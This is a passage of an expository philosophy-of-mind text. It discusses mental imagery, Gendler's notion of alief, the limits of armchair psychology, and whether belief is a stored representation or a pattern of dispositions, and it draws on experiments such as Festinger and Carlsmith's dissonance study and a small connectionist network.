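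So the straight line does not show that a person experiences a turning image. Its implications for the picture theory are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes two meanings of "mental imagery": an experience, and a picture-like representation supposed to underlie it. Someone might have the representation without the experience. Alternatively, people with aphantasia may do the task by a different process that also takes longer for larger angles. In that case, the mimicry Anderson described between models also occurs between people.

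A 2025 brain-scanning study by Chang and colleagues in *Current Biology* bears on the first possibility. When people with aphantasia tried to imagine a pattern, the researchers could identify it from activity in the primary visual cortex about as well as they could for other people. But a method for reading this activity that worked when both groups looked at patterns also worked when people without aphantasia imagined them, and failed when people with aphantasia tried to. This suggests that something about the pattern is present in their visual cortex in a changed form, without any experience of seeing it. We can't tell from this whether that form is a picture or a description, or whether they use it to answer questions.

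Philosophers who rely on reflection have much less evidence than these researchers. They can notice that imagining feels like looking, but so could the participants in the experiments, and such impressions are not always reliable. Several students in the map experiment said they had slowed down over short distances because some of the landmarks were crowded together, but Kosslyn and colleagues found no sign of this in their response times. Pylyshyn adds that when we think we are examining an image, we are really thinking about the thing imagined, so an island can seem wide and sunlit without anything in the head being wide or sunlit.

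When rival models predict the same behaviour, this is a problem for philosophers whose account of imagining requires inner pictures, or whose account of belief requires inner sentences. It is less of a problem for those who claim only that some inner state carries information about the object, since both of Anderson's models of the tilted R contain such a state. Disputes about the form of an inner state may also be settled eventually. In 1978 it was reasonable to think that response times could not show how people search their memory, but later tests used response times to show this.

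## The glass walkway: should philosophers invent new mental states?

The two sides in the imagery debate agreed that people have mental images but disagreed about what form the images take. Philosophers sometimes go further and propose a new kind of mental state. One such proposal began with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Soon after it opened in 2007, a New York Times reporter saw a woman there holding the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. She didn't dare move to the transparent middle.

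Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes a typical visitor who sincerely says that the glass will support her, but who trembles, sweats and wants to get across as soon as possible. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that people who walk to the middle must believe the walkway is safe, since nobody who doubted it would step onto it. She argues that they are also in another state, which she calls an *alief*, with a content something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

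A typical alief has three parts that tend to occur together: a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk these are the look of a cliff edge, fear, and muscles preparing to retreat. Something in the surroundings or in the person's own thoughts sets the alief off, whether or not she notices. Unlike a belief, it can affect behaviour without the help of a desire. A person can also have an inactive alief, if the right trigger would activate it.

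Several of Gendler's other examples come from the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one study, people ate a square of chocolate fudge, and the experimenters then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like realistic dog faeces. People knew both were fudge, but they were very reluctant to eat the second. In an example from her own life, Gendler had left her wallet at home before a trip and borrowed cash from a friend. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet with her, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

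She hadn't forgotten where the wallet was, since she was talking about it. Doubt doesn't explain the cases either. Someone who screams at a slime monster in a film doesn't leave the cinema feeling lucky that it stayed on the screen. Gendler uses two more of Rozin's experiments to argue against imagination, which looks like a more promising explanation. In the first, people labelled two bottles of sugar "sugar" and "sodium cyanide", choosing which label went on which, and were then reluctant to consume sugar from the "cyanide" bottle. They may have imagined that it held poison. In the follow-up, the "cyanide" label was replaced by "not sodium cyanide, not poison", which should have led people to imagine the absence of cyanide, but they were still reluctant, though somewhat less so. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" had set off an association, and that the "not" did little to stop it.

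### One state or three?

Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, asks what we gain by grouping a representation, a feeling and an impulse under a new name. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop seems to cause anxiety that makes the visitor hesitate. If so, the best explanation may describe how these parts interact without mentioning alief. Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, similarly objects that in each of Gendler's examples, one of the parts explains the behaviour. He would accept alief as a new kind of state if it had some effect or property that its parts did not account for.

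The examples may not even need the same explanation. One could explain the search for the wallet by habit, the scream in the cinema by imagination, and the trembling on the glass by perception and fear. Gendler herself attributes the dizziness people feel on high glass floors to a mismatch between signals from the eyes, the inner ear and the rest of the body, and there was no such mismatch when she searched her bag.

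Gendler replies in a footnote that a state isn't a compound of three states just because we need three words to describe it. Perhaps the bundle comes first, in infants who associate their mothers with warmth and with getting ready to drink, and beliefs and desires separate out from it later. This claim would need support from studies of infants.

Mandelbaum also presents Gendler with a dilemma about the representation in an alief. If it is a proposition, which can serve as a premise in reasoning, then an alief looks very much like a belief, because the belief that there is a tiger in one's bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. If it is only a string of associated ideas, such as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", then it doesn't specify what to avoid, so it doesn't explain why the people in Rozin's study avoided one particular drink rather than something else in the room.

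That last argument isn't decisive, because the sight of the glass is what sets off the reaction. A rat that has had shocks in one corner of its cage keeps away from that corner, and few people would credit it with a premise. Mandelbaum's other example is harder to explain by association. People will pay extra for clothes that a celebrity they admire has worn, but much less extra if someone has since washed them. Washing has no strong unpleasant associations that could cancel the pleasant ones. Buyers seem to infer, without noticing it, that washing removes something the celebrity left behind. He suspects that the state behind the inference is an ordinary belief, though an unconscious one that contradicts what the buyers would say. (A fan might also just want a bandana with George Clooney's sweat on it, in which case she needs neither an alief nor an irrational belief.)

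Nagel sets out the best defence of alief before raising her own doubts. Some of our responses may naturally come in packages, including parts we would not have chosen separately. If so, a word for the package is useful as long as its parts are unusual or work together in an unusual way. Nagel finds two unusual features in Gendler's account. The representation in an alief follows how things look and doesn't have to be accurate in the way a belief does, and it leads to behaviour without a desire in between.

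The second feature makes it hard to explain the behaviour of animals, which on Gendler's account may have aliefs but no beliefs. A hungry animal and a full one may both know where some food is hidden, but only the hungry one goes to get it. Gendler could say that the two have different aliefs, but an explanation by belief and desire would then be simpler. Or she could say that desires strengthen and weaken aliefs, but this would make aliefs more like beliefs.

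### The case against armchair psychology

*Armchair psychology* consists of claims about how minds work inside that rest on reflection and everyday examples, not on experiment. The dispute over alief suggests a general argument against it:

1. A philosopher can add a new mental state at almost no cost.
2. Everyday examples usually fit several incompatible accounts of what is going on inside.
3. The new state may only restate the puzzle that it is supposed to explain.
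4. The philosophical question may have an answer that doesn't mention the state.
5. So philosophers should avoid building their accounts on states of this kind.

Naming a new mental state is easy. In another footnote, Gendler suggests "cesire" for a state related to desire as alief is to belief, and leaves open what sort of state it might be. Other philosophers have proposed that people who say the Earth is flat don't believe it but mistake their imaginings for beliefs. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy calls the proposed states "shmeliefs" and argues that we can do without most of them, because some of these people are insincere and what the rest believe explains much of the evidence. Defending a new state is harder, and Gendler did a good deal of that work when she compared alief with the alternatives.

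Her examples do leave several accounts standing. Apart from Gendler's own account and Mandelbaum's suspicion about contradictory beliefs, there is the view that Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, takes of people who sincerely profess racial equality but often act otherwise, which is that they are in between believing and not believing. Here is how the accounts would apply to the Skywalk:

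| Account | Does the visitor believe she is safe? | Why does she tremble? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and alief | Yes | She alieves danger |
| Contradictory beliefs | Yes, but she also unconsciously believes she is in danger | Because of the unconscious belief |
| In-between belief | Not quite yes and not quite no | Left open |
| Belief and separate reactions | Yes | The sight of the drop causes fear and an impulse to step back |

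More stories about nervous visitors would not help us choose between the accounts in the table, because every account allows for them. The accounts also need not apply equally to all cases. Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims.

Mandelbaum suggests looking for cases in which evidence changes a person's beliefs while her aliefs stay the same. But beliefs can also resist evidence. He mentions members of doomsday cults who became more confident after the predicted date had passed. A better experiment would have one group of nervous visitors study the strength of the glass and another cross the walkway many times. If studying changed only what people said and crossing changed only how they stepped, that would be good evidence that different kinds of learning control the two. But it would not show that the fear and the impulse to retreat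 belong to a single state.

Alief would merely restate the puzzle if the trembling were our only evidence of it, which was Skinner's complaint about thirst. But Gendler's account also predicts that closing one's eyes should reduce the trembling, because that removes the trigger, and that an emergency should not reduce it much. She imagines having to cross a glass bridge to save her child, and expects that she would cross but still shudder. She adds that people can get used to such things by forming new associations. However, anyone who explains the trembling by a learned or inborn fear of visible drops would make the same predictions, so they support the idea of an automatic reaction more than the idea of a three-part state.

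Whether philosophers need alief depends on what they want it for. One view Gendler argues against is that to believe something is just to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The visitor is a problem for this view because she believes that she is safe but doesn't act entirely as if she were. This objection requires only that something besides belief and desire affects behaviour. Gendler also wants to support Aristotle's advice to train our habits to agree with our considered beliefs. Here it matters a great deal whether practice, but not argument, changes the unwanted reaction, which is a question about what happens inside people.

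### The case for proposing states anyway

A philosopher who refuses to posit aliefs still has to say what the visitor believes, and it is hard to do this without assuming some psychology. Gendler counts the visitor's attitude that she is safe as a belief because it would change at once if she learned that the glass was weak, whereas her fear doesn't respond to evidence in the same way. Marley-Payne objects that what people say is not always so responsive. A meat-eater may hear many reports about cruelty in slaughterhouses and go on saying that eating meat is fine until he visits one. A mathematics student may have to read a proof several times before she believes that some infinities are larger than others. By contrast, a baseball fielder runs to the right place to catch a ball although he can't say where it will land, so his movements respond to visual evidence that doesn't affect what he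 says.

Marley-Payne concludes that neither side of a divided person has a special claim to be the one that believes, and he prefers to tie belief to action. Someone who disagrees with him about that can still accept that the argument depends on how speech and movement respond to evidence, which psychologists can measure. The traditional picture of an agent whose beliefs and desires produce everything she does on purpose is also a psychological model, though it is so familiar that it may not look like one. A philosopher who uses it while ignoring psychology still relies on the old hidden states without checking them.

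Philosophers' proposals have also given experimenters something to test, as happened with the false-belief test for chimpanzees and children. Alief has at least made the questions more precise. In 1969 the philosopher H. H. Price described "half-beliefs", such as the superstition of a man who avoids walking under ladders unless he is late for a train. Gendler's bridge case suggests that fear of a visible drop doesn't disappear so easily. An experimenter could vary how much people gain by hurrying and see whether the two reactions weaken at different rates. There would be less reason to run this comparison if nobody had proposed a distinction between the states.

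A third reply defends reflection itself. Strevens (2019), in *Thinking Off Your Feet*, concentrates on the *method of cases*, in which philosophers judge whether an example belongs to a category such as causation or right action. Suppose a woman reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most philosophers judge that she doesn't know the time, although her belief is true and she has good reason for it. They can make this judgment without a definition of knowledge. If the judgment draws on reliable information that they have never put into words, reflecting on many such cases could make that information explicit.

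In *The Philosopher in the Armchair*, a post about the book, Strevens acknowledges that the beliefs behind these judgments may be false. With natural kinds, such as gold or tigers, experience can correct our mistakes, but a philosopher in an armchair seems to have only more judgments to go on. Strevens still thinks philosophical categories are enough like natural kinds for reflection to be reliable and to teach us something substantial. *Reformulating Philosophical Methodology or Rebuilding Our Picture of Philosophy* (2022), a review of the book, questions several of its assumptions and points out that this kind of analysis has not been very successful so far.

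Even if Strevens is right, his defence helps Gendler with only half of her account. People have ascribed beliefs to one another all their lives, so they may know a lot about belief that they can't state, and Gendler may draw on that knowledge when she judges that the visitor believes she is safe. But nobody had classified anything as an alief before Gendler invented the word. We have all experienced sudden fear and habits that continue when they shouldn't, but we can't tell from that experience whether one kind of state causes both.

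### No separate level for persons

Some philosophers would protect their accounts from all this by distinguishing two levels. The *personal level* consists of the things we say of whole people, for example that the visitor is afraid or believes she is safe. The *subpersonal level* consists of processes inside her that she can't observe by introspection, such as the detection of edges in the visual system. Rupert's *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* describes a "Received View" on which philosophers can learn about the personal level by reflection, and the job of cognitive science is to find out which mechanisms make the personal-level facts possible. On this view, scientists could discover how the visitor manages to believe something, but not that philosophers had misunderstood what was going on.

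Rupert argues that cognitive science doesn't work like this. Vision scientists, for example, look for the best model of repeatable results, such as people's reports of an object's shape or tilt. He says he has found no case in which scientists rejected an otherwise better model because it conflicted with an armchair claim about persons. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that we can know without experiment that individuals perceive, and that perceptual states therefore belong to the individual. Rupert replies that grammar makes such claims too easy to make. We can say that certain cells in Joe's eye are firing, or that Joe is in the state of having those cells fire, but the second wording doesn't reveal a new level of reality.

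In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert proposes instead a mind without levels. On his view, the best models of intelligent behaviour mix conscious states and memories with processes that nobody can introspect, in whatever combination fits the data. He cites Gendler's description of beliefs and aliefs operating side by side as an early hint of this view. Rupert doesn't deny that beliefs exist, and he thinks the best models may well include them, but only if they help to fit the data, as every other part of a model must.

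If Rupert is right, a philosopher can't dismiss the visitor's trembling as something her nervous system does while *she* believes that she is safe. The trembling and the belief both help to explain why she edges along the side. His argument is strongest against philosophers who claim to know by reflection what produces behaviour. It is weaker against someone who only wants to say what we mean when we say that the visitor believes she is safe, just as one can say what fragility is without describing molecules. Rupert would answer that our everyday concept of belief has no special authority if we want to know what human minds are like. That is fair, but people also have reasons to ask what counts as believing, such as when they decide whether the visitor was honest in telling her nervous friend that the walkway was safe.

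### Three policies

Philosophers could posit a new state whenever they find a puzzling example, and leave others to discover which of these states exist. This produces plenty of hypotheses and does little harm while everyone treats them as hypotheses, but other theories may start to depend on a state before anyone has tested for it. Gendler already suggests in her paper, while warning that this is somewhat simplistic, that Aristotle's ethics is an ethics of alief and Kant's an ethics of belief.

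A stricter policy is to posit only what experiments support. Applied to Rozin's studies, it would allow automatic associations and feelings that persist when people know better, but not yet a single state that unites them. A philosopher who follows this policy needs to wait for results that other laboratories can repeat. Gendler relied heavily on studies by the psychologist John Bargh. In one, people walked more slowly to the lift after rearranging sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". She took this as an example of alief, and wrote that hundreds of studies had put the general phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt. But in 2012 Stéphane Doyen and his colleagues timed people's walking with infrared sensors and failed to reproduce the slowing.

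The remaining policy is to frame an account that stays neutral about internal states. Marley-Payne comes close when he says that the visitor has two "belief-like states", one guiding what she says and the other guiding her trembling, and asks which is a belief. But this still assumes that there are two states. Every account in the table can accept the more neutral description that she speaks, plans and bets like someone who is safe, while she sweats and holds on like someone who is in danger.

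The neutral policy is the best starting point for a philosopher who wants to say what belief is, because the account won't fail if alief turns out not to exist. The policy is much less useful to the visitor if she wants to stop trembling. She needs to know whether to read about the glass or keep walking across it, and she can't learn that from a description that fits every account.

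## Belief: a stored representation or a pattern of dispositions?

The visitor on the glass walkway is a hard case because what she says doesn't match how she reacts. The two main accounts of belief are easier to compare in someone whose words and reactions agree. Schwitzgebel's usual example is Cynthia, who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and gets up from her couch to fetch it.

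### Two accounts of Cynthia

On the dispositional account, Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge because she fits a *stereotype* closely enough. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) uses this word for the cluster of dispositions we associate with a belief. Cynthia is disposed to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to feel surprise if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The list is endless, and we recognise new items as they come up rather than learning each one, much as we can say what an intelligent person would do in a situation we have never considered.

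Each disposition holds only if other things are equal. If Cynthia wants to keep the beer for herself, she may tell her roommate that there isn't any. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024) raised the case of Bill, who knows that taxes are due on April 15 but doesn't care. Schwitzgebel suggested that Bill would behave in the usual way if he wanted to file on time, but took seriously the complaint that such answers are "too hand-wavy". An exception is convincing only if we can say what produces it, which usually requires mentioning the person's other beliefs and desires. A dispositionalist then has to define all these states together, as a network connected to behaviour and experience at its edges.

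On the representational account, Cynthia has a stored item with the content *there is beer in the fridge*, which she retrieves both to plan her trip and to answer anyone who asks about beer. The phrase "belief box" marks the difference between believing something and, say, hoping for it. Cynthia can believe that there is beer in the fridge while her roommate only hopes so, because each has a representation with the same content but uses it differently. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) warn in *Against dispositionalism* that the box is not meant to be a single place in memory.

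*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, also by Schwitzgebel, calls an account of a property *deep* if it identifies the property with something that underlies and explains the surface patterns, and *superficial* if it identifies the property with the patterns themselves. Representationalism is therefore a deep account and dispositionalism a superficial one.

### Too much architecture

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, which came out in a 2026 collection, Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists commit themselves to far more cognitive architecture than anyone has evidence for. His target is a strong form of the view. An earlier post, *industrial grade realism about beliefs* (2019), finds it in the work of Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. It has four parts:

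- *Presence:* someone who believes P normally has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
- *Discreteness:* the representation is normally either there or not there.
- *Kinematics:* people act as they do because such representations interact with their desires.
- *Specificity:* there is a fact about exactly which representations did so on a given occasion.

Specificity leads to what Schwitzgebel calls the Problem of Causal Specification. Perhaps Cynthia got up because of the representation *there is beer in the fridge*, but it could also have been *there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door* or *there are three to six cheap bottles in the usual place*. If such descriptions can vary in nine independent ways, with ten options for each, there are a billion candidates, and Cynthia would readily agree to any of them. According to Specificity, a good enough brain scanner could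 show exactly which of them were active. It might then turn out to be false that she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, because the active representation was about Lucky Lager. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd, like insisting that exactly one sentence states the cause of the First World War.

A representationalist could answer that the scanner would make the explanation more precise without showing that the original explanation was wrong. If a representation about Lucky Lager moved Cynthia, it is still true that she got up because she believed there was beer. This is reasonable, but it means the words we use to ascribe a belief need not match the item in her head. Another answer is that Cynthia has one rich representation, such as a labelled map of the kitchen, which covers all the candidates. Schwitzgebel replies that too much follows from a map. If the map contains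 a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe that. Cynthia also can't use the whole map at once, so we would still have to ask which parts she used.

The Problem of Tacit Belief concerns what Cynthia has in memory before she wants a beer. If she believes there are four bottles in the door, she presumably also believes there are fewer than five, fewer than six, and so on without end. Nobody thinks she stores all of these separately. Representationalists therefore distinguish *core* beliefs, which have their own stored representations, from *tacit* beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from the core ones. But they still need to explain which beliefs are core.

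Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can test whether a belief is stored. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should be quicker to judge that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127, because the second judgment needs an inference. They admit that speed isn't a perfect guide, since it may take longer to remember the password for a website you rarely visit than to work out something you have never considered. So a researcher would be testing both the claim about storage and a theory of how long retrieval and inference take. John Anderson raised the same difficulty about mental images.

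### In-between belief

The remaining difficulty, which Schwitzgebel calls the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, is that sometimes neither "he believes it" nor "he doesn't" seems right. Over many years, a man may forget the name of someone he once knew, and for part of that time he can recognise the name but can't recall it. There is no single day on which he stops believing that this was the person's name. In this state of *in-between belief*, he has some of the dispositions in the stereotype and lacks others, so a careful speaker would describe the mixture instead of answering yes or no.

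Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017) gives a more detailed example. Daniel, a graduate student, sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He tips generously and defends this view to his conservative uncle. But he talks down to a man clearing tables at a diner, and he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking. He would find it rude if a poorly dressed customer interrupted a well-dressed one in a shop, but he usually wouldn't notice the reverse. He can even be condescending to a housekeeper while denouncing snobbery to them.

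Schwitzgebel compares Daniel to someone who is brave in some ways and cowardly in others. Once we have described such a person fully, we don't need to look for a hidden fact about whether he is really brave. How we classify such cases is partly up to us. Schwitzgebel recommends counting Daniel as less than a full believer, because this directs our attention to how people live as well as what they say.

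Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would explain Daniel's case by *fragmentation*, the idea that a person's beliefs are divided among several stores that need not agree. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a certain street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. If these beliefs were stored in different fragments, he could use each of them without noticing the conflict. Similarly, Daniel may have an egalitarian belief that he uses when he speaks and plans, and a contrary belief that influences his quicker reactions. The man who is forgetting a name may still have it stored. Even if an item is either stored or not, access to it can come in degrees, depending on how easily he can retrieve it and which processes can use it.

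This shows that representationalists can allow for gradual change. The approach works less well for Daniel, whose attitudes don't divide neatly into egalitarian speech and snobbish reflexes. When he stops and listens to a poor person's story, he sometimes feels real admiration. A theorist could add more fragments to cover this, but with enough of them the theory would fit any mixture of behaviour, unless the theorist also specified in advance which fragment a given situation would bring into use. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also deny that dispositionalists deal with such cases better, and recommend that representationalists pay more attention to the variety of formats in which people store beliefs.

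### Why stay on the surface?

The three problems count against a strong form of representationalism, but they don't by themselves show that belief is superficial. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel offers an intuitive, a pragmatic and a scientific argument that it is.

Schwitzgebel's intuitive argument, like the case of Rudolfo the tax lawyer, concerns an alien whose insides are very different from ours. This one recoils in horror from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, and otherwise acts, feels and reasons like a human who finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would naturally say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If a creature had our inner architecture but none of these dispositions, we would naturally say that it didn't believe they are hideous.

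A representationalist can accept these intuitions but doubt that they settle much. Suppose explorers find animals that look and behave exactly like cats but have different DNA and share no ancestors with our cats. Many people would call them cats, but a biologist would have good reason to disagree. Much therefore depends on whether belief is more like being a cat or being an extravert. Someone who always acts, feels and thinks as extraverts do is an extravert, whatever is going on in her brain, and Schwitzgebel holds that belief works the same way.

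The pragmatic argument is that we ascribe beliefs because we want to know how people will act, feel and reason. Suppose that Trina and Jordan both have every disposition that goes with finding plaid dungarees hideous, but Jordan's inner architecture is so unusual that a strict representationalist would deny that he believes it. Even if we said that Jordan "schmelieves" it, someone choosing a birthday present would want a word for what the two have in common, and would also need it for new acquaintances whose architecture nobody has examined. Schwitzgebel concludes that "believe" already had this more useful meaning, or should have had it. But the difference in architecture could matter a great deal to someone who wanted to change Trina's and Jordan's minds.

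The scientific argument is a reply to the charge that superficialism ignores cognitive science. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to research on human cognitive architecture, but he says a general account of belief should leave room for aliens and future machines that might work differently. (For machines that may have no experiences, he suggests the separate term "belief*".) Personality psychologists study extraversion by its surface pattern without being considered unscientific.

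### What experiments say about belief

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend *psychofunctionalism*, a form of functionalism that uses experimental psychology instead of common sense to specify the causal role of a belief. They list many generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs, including that people acquire beliefs automatically, feel uncomfortable when they meet contrary evidence, and become more convinced of a claim by thinking about it. They argue that dispositionalists can report these generalisations but can't explain them.

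One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is a card-sorting task. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this difference by the structure of people's beliefs about the task. In the second group, a person who sees a spade has to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist who said that the second group is disposed to sort slowly would only be restating the result.

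They give more space to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known experiment on it in 1959. Male students at Stanford spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. The experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an accomplice, that the tasks were fun. A control group told no such lie. Afterwards an interviewer asked all of them how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. With 20 students in each group, the averages were:

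| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 |
| Paid $1 to lie | +1.35 |
| Paid $20 to lie | −0.05 |

If rewards simply made people like what they were doing, the $20 group should have given the highest rating. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by a conflict among beliefs. The $1 group believed they were good people but also that they had lied for almost nothing. Without noticing, they removed the conflict by coming to believe the tasks had been fun, so that what they had said no longer seemed a lie. The $20 group already had a good enough reason for lying.

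Later evidence for this explanation is mixed. In 2024 David Vaidis and his colleagues reported a replication of a related experiment, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People wrote essays against their own opinions, and the researchers varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their attitudes more, since they can't blame the experimenter, but the two groups ended up with similar attitudes. People who freely wrote against their own opinions did end up with different attitudes from people who freely wrote about a neutral topic. So writing the essays may have changed some minds, but perhaps only because people found their own arguments persuasive.

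The other experiment, which Jack Brehm published in 1956, tested whether choosing something makes people like it more. Participants rated household appliances, chose one of two as a gift, and then rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that this change happens only when people don't remember their original ranking, and that it is stronger in people with amnesia, who can't form new explicit memories. They take this as evidence that the reasoning is unconscious.

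In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this design can produce the same result even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman hastily ranks some albums, and an experimenter asks her to choose between two that she placed next to each other. She actually likes one enough to rank it four positions above the other, so she chooses that one. A second ranking will on average put it that far above the other, although her preferences haven't changed. Chen and Risen also found that the gap between chosen and rejected items grew when people ranked everything twice *before* choosing, so the choice couldn't have caused it.

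Researchers have since designed versions that avoid the problem. In 2021 Hadar Enisman and her colleagues combined 43 such studies and found that choosing does change preferences, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which supports Brehm's basic claim. The evidence from amnesia is weaker, because a patient with stable preferences could produce the same pattern without any unconscious reasoning. And in 2017 Mariam Chammat and her colleagues reported that preferences changed only for items that people remembered having chosen or rejected.

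Some other findings on the list have also held up poorly when tested. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that people with very strong beliefs become even more convinced when they meet contrary evidence. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and reported in 2019 that no correction had this effect.

Even if all the findings were secure, they would support representationalism about belief only indirectly. If people unconsciously change a belief because it contradicts another, something inside them must respond to what the two beliefs are about. That is good evidence for inner states with content. But a dispositionalist can accept such states and still define belief as a pattern of dispositions.

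### Two layers

*Two-Layer Metaphysics* develops this reply. On this view, to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, and a creature's architecture explains how it has them. If humans have representations in a language of thought, having them counts as believing only because they produce that pattern. Something else might produce it in a different species. Schwitzgebel reports that he and Mandelbaum agreed in conversation that this partly reconciles their views.

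Rudolfo's case shows why Schwitzgebel doesn't want to combine the layers. He asks whether we need to scan or dissect Rudolfo before we can say that Rudolfo believes taxes are due on April 15. If not, requiring a particular architecture makes no difference to whether we say he believes it. If so, a scan could show that Rudolfo has no beliefs at all, and we would have to invent another word for what he shares with us. A representationalist could take the middle position that Rudolfo's behaviour is strong but not conclusive evidence of the right architecture, as symptoms are evidence of an infection. That avoids the dilemma only if we accept that a scan could one day prove us wrong about Rudolfo.

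Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already argued that philosophers should base their account of what belief is on the best explanation of how beliefs behave, rather than separate the two. On their view, if representations explain how beliefs behave, belief is a relation to representations. But molecular structure explains fragility without being part of what fragility is, so they need a reason to think belief is different.

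In a two-layer account, the upper layer can still explain behaviour. Even if Cynthia's belief is partly a disposition to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, saying that she went because she believed there was beer there tells us more than that she tends to go. It rules out other reasons, such as wanting ketchup, and allows us to predict that an empty shelf will surprise her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that knowing someone is conscientious can help us understand why he has no credit-card debt and predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they deny that such an explanation describes a mechanism, and they are right. Explaining how Cynthia gets from wanting a beer to standing at the fridge requires the lower layer.

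It is harder to say whether a disposition can *cause* the behaviour that it is a disposition to produce. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue as follows:

1. A disposition causes nothing until some event triggers it, as a blow triggers the breaking of a fragile glass.
2. If the cause is really whatever underlies the disposition, it must be either neural or psychological.
3. Nobody has found a kind of neural state that goes with each belief, and the obvious psychological candidates are representations.
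4. If the dispositionalist chooses representations, there is little left to disagree about.
5. If she denies that beliefs are causes, she can't explain how believing two things leads someone to infer a third.

Step 1 applies equally to stored representations, because an item in Cynthia's memory also does nothing until something, such as wanting a beer, leads her to retrieve it. The disposition is also different from the trip, since Cynthia could have had it all afternoon and never got up. So we can't rule out the belief as a cause of her trip by saying that it *consists* in making such trips.

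The disposition and the behaviour are still closely connected, since we identify the disposition partly by the behaviour it leads to. This is compatible with causation in Eronen's sense, because intervening on Cynthia's belief would change what she does. If her roommate tells her that he has drunk the last bottle, she loses the belief and stays on the couch. Owens (2014) also argues that we can explain behaviour causally by ascribing dispositions. Schwitzgebel himself is not sure what to say about this. Facts about what would have happened if Cynthia's belief had been different will not satisfy someone who thinks that a cause must be a particular thing inside her that pushes her towards the kitchen.

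Some philosophers reject both accounts. In *lack of attitude* (2026), from the same collection, Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas argue that when we ascribe beliefs, we use idealised models of a more complicated mind. If so, "Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge" can be useful and roughly accurate without naming either a stored item or an exact pattern of dispositions.

### A network with no separate sentences

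The two-layer view would survive if human memory turned out to be nothing like a store of sentences, but William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that everyday psychology would not survive this.

They built a small neural network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each input was a sentence such as "dogs have fur", coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, half for the subject and half for the predicate. They trained the network on 16 sentences, repeatedly adjusting the strengths of its connections until the output was above 0.9 for the true sentences and below 0.1 for the false ones. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connections, and many of them contribute to the answer for any one sentence. So no part of the network stored only the information that dogs have fur.

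They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". The connection strengths differed throughout the two networks, and no separate part of the second contained the extra information. A list, by contrast, would have gained one line and otherwise stayed the same.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon held that everyday psychology requires beliefs to be more like separate items on a list. We suppose that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time, and that a particular belief or desire can cause an action while others play no part. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that he unplugged the phone. Alice may go to her office because she wants to send some emails, even though she also wants to speak to her assistant and would have gone for that reason alone. They argued that nothing in a network like theirs could play these separate roles.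 They concluded that if the best models of human memory are of this kind, beliefs don't exist, any more than phlogiston does.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that such networks have no separate part for each sentence but denies that the rest follows. A representation can be spread across many connections and still affect what the network does. Even if the theory of networks did not need such scattered states, they could be causes at another level of description. She compares them to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists can say causes the disease even if biochemists find nothing special about its complicated structure. A network also does not need a separate part for each belief to lose one at a time. Egan cites a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which a single representation can come or go although it is spread over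 many connections. In any case, Henry has lost more than one belief, since he has also forgotten that he unplugged *something*.

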